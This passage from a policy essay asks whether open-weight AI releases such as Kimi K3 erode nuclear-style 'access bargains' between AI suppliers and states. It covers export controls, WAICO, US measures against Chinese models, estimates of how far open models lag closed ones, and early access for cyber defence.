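The MAGIC plan has the same weakness. If its consortium can share an advance with one more member at no cost, an outside developer can share a comparable one with every non-member at no cost. Only the moratorium on other developers would protect the offer, and it would have to cover every country able to produce a rival model. A country that stops releasing open models on its own loses users and influence abroad, and regains no leverage while another country continues. The Wire China suggests that the United States and China could start cooperating on AI with the governance of open-weight models. An understanding between them about what to release would raise the value of either country's offer more than anything that country could do alone.

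Suppliers can also build an agreement around something that a rival's release does not provide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow only its parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The draft justifies this exclusion on safety grounds and does not present the chips as a reward for joining. Access to them would still be a reason to join, and publishing a model would not give non-members any chips.

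### What a violator would lose

An agreement has to give states a reason to keep its terms after they have joined. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a state that violates the NPT can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face diplomatic isolation and possible sanctions. Access to published weights cannot be withdrawn as a penalty. Nvidia's open letter in favour of open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. A state that breaks its promises keeps its copy, much as India kept the CIRUS reactor running after Canada withdrew its support.

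In the example, suppose that the state joined before the release and is now considering breaking the rules, which would gain it the 40 it gives up through restraint. While the value outside is 20, expulsion would take away 70, so the state has good reason to comply. After the release, expulsion would take away only 20, less than the state would gain by breaking the rules. A single release can therefore undo a bargain that has held for years, even if no member has changed its mind about AI. If the supplier had instead given the state weights in return for restraint, the state would keep their full value after breaking its promise and would have no material reason to comply.

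Hosted access is different because the company hosting the model can end it. Dennis and colleagues record that in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. A company that can exclude a country from the start can also cut off access later, or restore it as a reward.

Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars favour open weights partly because the owner of a foreign closed model could cut off service at any time. A government that reasons like this will put a low value on hosted access, especially for its armed forces or banks. If the supplier makes access easier to withdraw, its penalty becomes stronger, but a cautious state will give up less to get access.

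### Horowitz and Kahn on export cartels

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, objected to proposals, popular with the heads of AI companies, for an international agency modelled on the IAEA. They were not writing about access bargains, but they describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply some countries with material for energy and refuse others that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce enough to meet this condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no equivalent input.

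Horowitz and Kahn consider chips the closest candidate. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn accept this but expect the concentration to be temporary, and they point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Models are even harder to confine, because they are easy to copy and companies have commercial reasons to spread them widely. They conclude that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and add that good open models could also reduce states' demand for chips.

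Their condition applies directly to access bargains. Staying outside a bargain has little value only as long as the members control the supply, and they no longer do for models at K3's level. But Horowitz and Kahn draw the contrast with nuclear technology too sharply. The nuclear suppliers did not control everything a reactor needs either, as CIRUS showed, yet they still got something in return for what they did control.

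The window of time is also more useful for bargaining than for non-proliferation. A government trying to keep a technology from others altogether fails when the window closes, but one trying to keep other states in an agreement only needs to keep offering members something better than outsiders can get. A six-month lead could be enough if members value it more than what they give up through restraint, and if the supplier can keep renewing it.

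Later writers also leave some room for control. An article in Just Security agrees that open releases limit what export controls can achieve, but says the controls preserve leverage over critical points in the supply chain. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the nuclear comparison and defends it on other grounds, arguing that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. In this case, the lesson is that a bargain has to rest on something its members can still refuse to outsiders.

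### Past releases and continuing supply

Whether suppliers can renew their lead depends on what developers publish next. The copy of K3 that a ministry stored in July 2026 will work as well in 2030 as it does now, but the best models will by then do much more, so K3 will provide a smaller share of what AI can offer. Suppose that in the example its value drops from 70 to 40, out of 100 for the best models, while membership is still worth 90. Membership is then worth 50 more than staying outside, which exceeds the 40 the state gives up by joining, so it joins. Developers would have to keep releasing new models to keep the value of staying outside close to that of the best models.

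The Chinese government made the same distinction in October 2026. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It excluded any technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 exceeds that limit, but the controls would not cover it because Moonshot had already published it. A successor of the same size would need a licence, which developers would receive automatically if they released the model openly.

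For now, the supply continues. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with Chinese state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. But a government that issues licences automatically already has a procedure it could use to refuse them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Companies also hold models back for their own reasons. Cheung and Wang note that Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service.

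This weakens the argument that open release leaves nothing to trade, because that argument assumes developers will keep releasing models openly just because they have done so before. But Beijing still could not use open releases to reward one country and punish another, since a decision to publish or withhold a model applies to every state. To treat countries differently, it would have to supply models under licence or as a hosted service. It would also need developers elsewhere not to release comparable models, which is Horowitz and Kahn's condition applied to the next model. If no one else released them, American offers of access would also become more attractive, even if Washington had not improved them.

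## Whether open weights meet the demand for peaceful use

A state that downloads Kimi K3 gets a capable model and permission to use it. The second premise is that this amounts to the peaceful use that states would otherwise have to bargain for. Article IV offers a way to check this, because it sets out what states without nuclear weapons obtained on paper in a similar position. Four of its elements carry over to AI: a recognised right to civil use, equal treatment, help from countries able to give it, and a condition that the use stays peaceful.

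### Article IV applied to a downloaded model

Of the demands for peaceful use, published weights best meet the one for equal treatment. Kenya and Germany can download the same K3 on the same terms, and Moonshot cannot give either of them a better copy. Nuclear suppliers never offered comparably equal access.

Open weights provide only part of the help described in Article IV, which covers the exchange of equipment, materials and information. Weights are closest to information. They are more useful than the papers that scientists presented at Geneva in 1955, because a model can do work that a paper only describes. But they teach less, because an engineer can't learn from weights alone how to train the next model, whereas a physicist could learn from the Geneva papers how to design the next reactor. The download doesn't include equipment (chips and data centres) or AI's closest equivalents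 to materials, such as electricity and good data in local languages.

Article IV also obliges parties, in vague terms, to keep helping with peaceful nuclear use. Moonshot has no such duty. Its licence lets a ministry use K3 indefinitely but does not commit the company to publishing a successor. The licence also binds only Moonshot and the user, so a third government would not be breaking any promise if it tried to obstruct the use of K3.

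No treaty recognises a right to peaceful use of AI. A state may run any software it likes unless it has agreed otherwise, but it has no provision like Article IV to cite when others try to restrict its civil use of AI.

K3's licence has no peaceful-use condition beyond the general duty to obey the law, and recipients will see this as an advantage over Article IV.

### What recipient states ask for

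In official texts, the demand is for capacity more than for models. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a body based in Beijing, China initiated a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024. Capacity-building covers the training, institutions and infrastructure that let a country use a technology for itself. A country can have many models and still be short of all three. The resolution is a recommendation, so it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for them.

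WAICO, China's new AI organisation, has the same emphasis. Its 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body meant to promote cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, which also reports that China had proposed the organisation a year earlier without winning formal approval. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

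President Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the founding ceremony. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He said China would also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Xi urged everyone to encourage open source, but the list of pledges contains no models, chips or computing power.

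China proposed the organisation and chose the pledges, so these texts mainly show what one supplier thinks recipient states will find attractive. Other evidence suggests that these states want something somewhat different. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that governments that talk about "AI sovereignty" mostly want agency, the ability to make choices in their own interest in a field that the United States and China dominate. Few expect to build everything themselves. They want assured access to foreign models and hardware, and enough capacity at home to cope if somebody interrupts that access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise found that developing countries stressed sovereignty and control over AI, while weak infrastructure and gaps in education held back the spread of AI.

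Tanzania and Cameroon were both hedging in this way to avoid relying on a single foreign supplier, and open weights help with that. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the head of Tanzania's ICT commission told the news site Semafor about a national model that local start-ups could build on using either Chinese or American AI. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement a few weeks later. Cameroon was piloting a small model for civil servants, which it trained on its own government data and ran on an IBM mainframe.

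### What China still promises

Cheung and Wang's remark that "the benefits have already been handed over" is true only of models. No member has to wait for a model, which may explain why Xi did not pledge any.

Open weights deliver only part of the action plan that Chinese ministries issued on the day of the speech. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives: high-quality data, access to computing power, open-source sharing, applications across industry, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good. Published weights fall under open-source sharing and help somewhat with applications, but contribute little to the rest. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds industrial cooperation platforms and support for capacity-building in developing countries. The plan does not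 mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) presents it as the new body's to-do list.

It is unclear whether China will deliver. The official English summaries of the plan give no quantities or deadlines for computing power. The number of training places is firm but small, at 5,000 over five years, or about eight a year for each country if China divided them evenly among 130. Semafor cites the technology analyst Kyle Chan's view that China's AI diplomacy has little substance so far. If Chan is right, the models are the main benefit that recipients have received, and most of what they asked for at the UN has yet to be provided.

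Xi offered the training to developing countries in general and did not limit it to WAICO members, let alone to states that accept inspection. So China is not currently trading these benefits for restraint. But China decides who gets a training place, which it cannot do with a published file, and it could start attaching conditions at any time.

### Downloads and sustained use

Open-weight models have been widely adopted. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, and that uptake has been quick in Africa and Latin America. In March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives (versions modified by other people) of Alibaba's Qwen models. By November there were more than 150,000, and Google's models were second with 83,000, according to Munga's 2026 Carnegie Endowment article, *China and the United States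 Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*.

These numbers measure interest better than benefit. A download counts the same whether a health ministry builds a service on the model or a student deletes it that evening. Automated systems may download the same files repeatedly, while a ministry may need only one copy to serve a thousand users. Many derivatives are experiments that nobody maintains.

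Finished projects are better evidence. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. This shows that a government can adapt a foreign open model to its own purposes. But Singapore is rich and has many engineers, so its example is weak evidence of what Laos or Togo could do with the same model.

Munga's Ugandan case involves a country more like those an access bargain would have to attract. Sunflower, a model for several of Uganda's languages, was built on Qwen 3. Its developer switched to Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but needed less computing power to run. They also fitted on a phone and could handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose models based on the product rather than its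 country of origin, and might well choose American ones if they were competitive.

This supports the second premise more than it might seem to. The developer cared about price and languages, and a model well short of the frontier was good enough. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) argues more generally that almost no organisation needs a model that can do everything, and that a smaller one, trained further on the organisation's own data, does better at its work. K3 is too large for most of these users to run, but they may not need it. The Ugandan case also shows that a country does not depend on any one publisher, since the developer would still have Gemma if Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen.

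Figures on continuing use are harder to find, and the good ones mostly cover countries other than those making the demand. Chinese models took the top three places by tokens processed on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Tokens are a better measure than downloads because they reflect how much a model is used. But OpenRouter sells hosted access, so its ranking excludes models that governments run on their own servers, as a government worried about being cut off would do. AsiaOne also reports that Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service and that Thomson Reuters uses a version it has substantially retrained. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that Chinese open models are widely used in the United States but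 that much of this use is hard to track even there.

How many downloads become services depends on skill and money. Stanford FSI describes a significant gap between the AI sovereignty projects that governments announce and what they can operate, since many projects lack clear funding or technical expertise. Some governments also distrust the models. Semafor's reporter left Geneva with the impression that many officials were wary of Chinese models whose makers had not disclosed the training data and whose answers on subjects such as Taiwan might follow Beijing's line. Semafor also quotes the China analyst Samm Sacks, who says that users can change such restrictions because the weights are open. That is correct, but changing them also requires technical expertise.

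The gap between having a model and using it changes the earlier numerical example, in which a release raised the value of staying outside an agreement from 20 to 70 and the state stayed out once that value passed 50. Suppose the state can turn only half of the additional 50 into working services because it lacks engineers, and that membership would supply them. The value of staying outside is then 45, and the state still joins. It would stay out only if it could use more than 60 percent of the additional value. A country like Singapore could presumably use well over that share, but many WAICO members may fall below it, and for them the second premise fails, at least until they have trained more people.

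### Measures against Chinese models in July 2026

Owning a copy of the weights does protect a state from being cut off, and states have good reason to fear that. In June 2026 Washington abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Semafor describes massive disruption for the foreign companies and governments using them. According to Stanford FSI, the reaction abroad was less about the models' dangers than about the discovery that the United States had a "kill switch".

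A month later K3 appeared, and officials in Washington began discussing how to restrict Chinese open models. They had been over much of this ground before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) recounts four ideas from earlier rounds:

- Adding Chinese AI developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.
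- A security advisory to discourage American companies from using the models.
- An executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Rules based on the department's powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation light had killed all four, but several of them had since left.

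The administration's public complaint in July was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that covertly distilled models on an industrial scale. Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on K3. The same article lists further proposals, including emergency economic powers and a ban on government use, and finds it puzzling to use export controls to stop Americans from importing something.

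Such measures could have cut off a ministry that rented K3 from an American cloud company, because a host facing unlimited liability for someone else's model would probably drop it. Sanctions on Moonshot might have had the same result, because large hosts need its agreement to sell access to K3 and American sanctions usually forbid dealings with the named company. Few poor countries have the hardware to run K3 themselves, so hosts matter a good deal to them.

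It is less clear how far American law reaches the model file itself. According to Ferrari, it is "unsettled at best" how export controls apply to a Chinese model already on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas. Other governments have mostly left downloaded models alone. Italy blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and Australia barred the company's app from official devices, but both were worried about data going to China, which doesn't happen when the model runs locally.

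American industry objected to the restrictions. In their open letter of 24 July, Nvidia and other companies warned against "premature restrictions on open models" and argued that open weights lower costs and prevent customers from being locked in to one provider. They proposed targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. The letter does not mention China. Just Security counted 179 signatories at first, with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joining later. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted action against distillation by Chinese companies.

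Many of the signatories sell chips, host models or build products on them, and they wrote on behalf of American users. Foreign governments benefited from the letter because their interests happened to coincide with those of Microsoft and Nvidia. With a right like the one in Article IV, those governments could have objected in their own name.

### What Washington has done since

The administration has not carried out the threats. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Entity List designation over distillation by mid-October, and Reuters reported, in a story AsiaOne carried on 20 November, that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Trade diplomacy seems to be part of the explanation. Even before K3, a government committee had approved additions to the list, but Washington left them unpublished. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek,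 CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) placed DeepSeek among the companies waiting. Officials who hold back an approved listing for the sake of trade talks can still publish it if the talks go badly.

They have chosen milder steps instead. Three security agencies issued a joint advisory in September. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters had found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The State Department has meanwhile been raising the alleged copying with foreign governments, so American diplomats may raise it with a state that builds on K3.

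Congress has concentrated on government purchasing. A House bill of 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models made by ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. Neither bill had become law when Zhou described them. The clause on derived models could affect recipient states directly, because a firm in Kampala that fine-tunes Qwen would not be able to sell the result to the American military.

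The House committees want to go further. In their report of 20 November, they compare Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove, and they recommend building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. They also concede that a model is much harder to trace than a radio on a tower, since anyone can download it once, adapt it and rename it. This difficulty protects a foreign ministry's copy better than any current law does.

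A measure aimed at chips may turn out to affect recipients the most. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November, as Washington tightened Chinese developers' access to computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing access, it expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more. No recipient state has standing to object to such a cutoff, although it would slow the supply of the models these states use.

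An AI agreement could give states some of the security that a downloaded model does not. West Germany and Japan wanted an assurance about reactors from the NPT. The equivalent for AI would be an American promise not to penalise members for using open models or companies for hosting them. This would not require Washington to give up any chips, and it could limit the promise to states that accept safety rules. The promise's value would depend on whether anyone believed it. Stanford FSI reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and governments that lost access to Fable in June have a recent reason for doubt.

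## Access to the most capable models as remaining leverage

Open-weight models don't give many recipient states everything they want. Suppliers can use this gap as leverage only if they control something that would fill it, and the third premise is that they do not. Closed frontier models are the obvious counterexample, because the best of them, as of December 2026, are more capable than anything a ministry can download, and their owners decide who may use them. How much restraint a state would accept in exchange for access depends on how far ahead these models are and what the state would do with the extra capability.

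### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. They take an open model and look for the date when the best closed models were about as good.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI first gave them 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February, so it was four months behind. AISI then tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The estimate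 of four to seven months comes from these two results. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it used few networks and none had active defenders. It also warned against projecting the trend. The closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched were older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest exploits.

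GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August, came closer to the most capable models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several cyber benchmarks in October and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier.

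The research group Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. This test is lenient toward open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of the scores re-estimated from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months.

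The newest general estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is shorter, at 93 days. It comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which was prompted by the cryptography announcements of early December and compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a score meant to stay comparable over time. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 337 points 93 days before. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer than they are on average.

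Two more things suggest that the usual figures are too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Epoch AI suspects this is because open developers tune their models harder for public tests. All these measures also leave out models that the leading companies keep to themselves, which would matter to a state negotiating with Washington if it had any chance of being offered one.

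### What a lag is worth while the leader keeps improving

A supplier that gives members each new model as it comes out keeps them ahead of outsiders, even though outsiders eventually get models that match each one. With a six-month lag, the advantage from any one model expires after six months, but the next model can renew it. K3.1 Pro had barely caught up with Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November). Fable 5.1 had scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). The 8-point difference equals the average gap between open and closed models that Epoch AI measured in the spring.

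The size of the advantage depends on the pace of progress as well as on the lag. One common yardstick is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If that length doubles every *D* months and open models trail by *L* months, closed models can handle tasks

**2^(L/D)**

times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months and a doubling time for closed models of 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74.

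Open models' lag, measured in months, can shrink while closed models' advantage holds steady or grows. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With the 2025 lag of six to ten months and the slower doubling, closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open ones could. With the 2026 lag of four to seven months and the faster doubling, the range is 1.8 to 2.8. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different periods and sets of models, but it gives no sign that closed models' advantage in hacking has disappeared.

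Mozilla also estimates a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models, shorter than for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months and suppliers would lose their lead. However, Epoch AI found that the gap has widened slightly since 2025, and trends fitted to a few models often fail to hold. Open models would also fall further behind if Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing their best work. Still, a supplier that signs a ten-year agreement is promising to stay ahead for ten years, which no company can guarantee.

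### Translation and finding flaws

A lead of this size is worth very little for many civil uses. Once a model translates a clinic's leaflets well enough for patients to follow them, a better one only makes the wording smoother. The developer of Uganda's Sunflower model chose a small model well short of the frontier. Mozilla judges that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, which covers most of what a ministry's staff would ask of a model.

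The length of open models' lag is a poor guide to how much leverage it provides. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, as large a gap as in hacking, but no government would admit inspectors in exchange for closing the gap in furniture assembly.

Finding flaws in software is different because the defender has an opponent. The defender needs to find a flaw before an attacker does, so even a small lead can be decisive, and an excellent model offers much less protection if attackers have the same one. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the strongest closed models. A supplier could offer that time in return for restraint.

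### A defender with six months' early access

Suppose a health ministry runs a national records system whose code contains 1,000 flaws that a new closed model can find but older models cannot. The ministry's engineers can fix 150 a month. Six months after the closed model appears, a developer publishes an equally capable open model, and attackers can then search for the flaws too.

If the ministry had access from the start, it has fixed 900 of the 1,000 flaws by the day attackers start looking, and it needs about three more weeks to fix the rest. Without early access, all 1,000 are still open that day, and fixing them takes almost seven months. One way to measure the danger is to add up the months each flaw stays open to attack.

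| Head start | Flaws left when attackers get an equal model | Months to fix the rest | Total exposure (flaw-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 6.7 | 3,333 |
| Three months | 550 | 3.7 | 1,008 |
| Six months | 100 | 0.7 | 33 |

Six months of early access removes 99 percent of the exposure, and three months removes 70 percent. The first months reduce exposure the most because each flaw fixed early also shortens the wait for the flaws queued behind it.

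This protection belongs under security in the condition for joining an agreement. In the earlier example, after the open release, membership gave the state 20 in extra civil value and cost it 40 in restraint, so it stayed out. Suppose it values complete protection of its records at 25. With a six-month head start the total comes to about 45 and it joins. With three months it comes to 37.5 and the state stays out. A lag that fell from six months to three could therefore end a bargain that rested on early access, although the closed model would still be ahead. (The example assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model in the meantime, which a stolen account could disprove.)

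*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale. Anthropic gave it instead to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. The article comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricted release worked, and the figure counts vulnerabilities that were found, whether or not they had been fixed. Even so, five months was long enough for the defenders to do a lot of useful work.

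In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models were already too good for restrictions on Mythos to matter. That was premature, because K3 still fell far short on the hardest tasks a month later. By the end of September, the argument was fair for Mythos Preview, but not for the closed models that followed it.

A supplier cannot reserve all of this protection for members. When a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries that have not joined. The supplier can withhold only some of the benefit from non-members, mainly searches for flaws in a state's own systems and early warning about flaws in shared ones.

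Early warning of security flaws is more valuable than it used to be, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A government that learns of a flaw from the public fix may have very little time to protect its systems.

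Z.ai rejects the idea that a few companies should decide who gets such help. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe its launch of GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, on the grounds that small security teams and open-source programmers need these tools too. Yet Axios reports that Z.ai also began by letting only selected security partners use the model, in controlled settings. A developer that intends to publish a model can therefore still offer selected partners a short head start.

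### The closed models that the diffusion rule left out

The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, published in the Federal Register as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, shows how open releases weaken an offer of access. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, over twice what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. The department reasoned that nobody planning to misuse AI would bother to divert a closed model when a stronger one was free.

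A state weighing an access bargain can reason in the same way about a closed model that is worse than one it can download.

Each better open release would have widened the exemption by raising its threshold, which could never have fallen because nobody can recall published weights. The department dropped the rule in May 2025, so officials never had to adjust the threshold. If the rule had survived and officials had judged power by the Progress Index, the release of K3.1 Pro in November 2026 would have exempted Claude Fable 5 and every weaker closed model, but Fable 5.2 would still have needed a licence.

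A free Chinese model has weakened the case for offering partner states American models one to three generations old, a proposal meant to share the benefits of AI without sharing power. By early December, the Chinese model matched the second-newest version of Fable and outperformed older ones. To offer states anything better than they already have, Washington would have to offer its newest models, which it has the most reason to withhold.

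### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A supplier can also share a frontier model's discoveries without sharing the model itself. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released in early December 2026, announced that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, are withholding their methods, and say that the public faces no immediate threat. The United States then briefed Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a report in The Record, quotes the British agency's assessment that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

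Governments that have not been briefed know that some encryption is weak, but not which algorithms are affected. Their main remedy is to switch to the newer American standards, which are public, designed to withstand quantum computers and, according to the companies, unaffected. But a country cannot replace the encryption in its banks, passports and military radios all at once, and a government that knows which algorithms are weak can decide what to replace first. A government that knows how to break them might also be able to read other countries' messages, which gives those countries another reason to want a briefing.

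Knowledge of this kind is easier to ration than a model. Washington can brief one ally and not another, whereas anyone can download Moonshot's weights. But Washington cannot take a briefing back, so a state that later breaks its promises loses only future briefings.

No public report suggests that Britain promised anything about AI in return, and it has been a close intelligence partner of the United States for decades. The episode is good evidence that a supplier can share frontier knowledge selectively, but not that it can obtain restraint in exchange. Withholding such a warning as leverage would also be hard to defend. If Washington refused to tell Kenya which algorithms were failing until Kenya accepted inspectors, it would leave Kenyan hospitals exposed, along with the American companies that exchange data with them.

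Findings of this sort may not stay secret for long either, since two companies reached them separately. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Once open models match the unreleased ones that made these discoveries, anyone with enough computing power can look for the same weaknesses.

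### Access that Washington can cut off

The main objection is that few states would accept lasting burdens for access that a foreign government can end overnight, as Washington did in June 2026. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls this unprecedented because the controls covered use of a model as well as the model itself. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

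The department then restored access for specific trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The interruption lasted only eighteen days, but a foreign customer could not have known that on 12 June.

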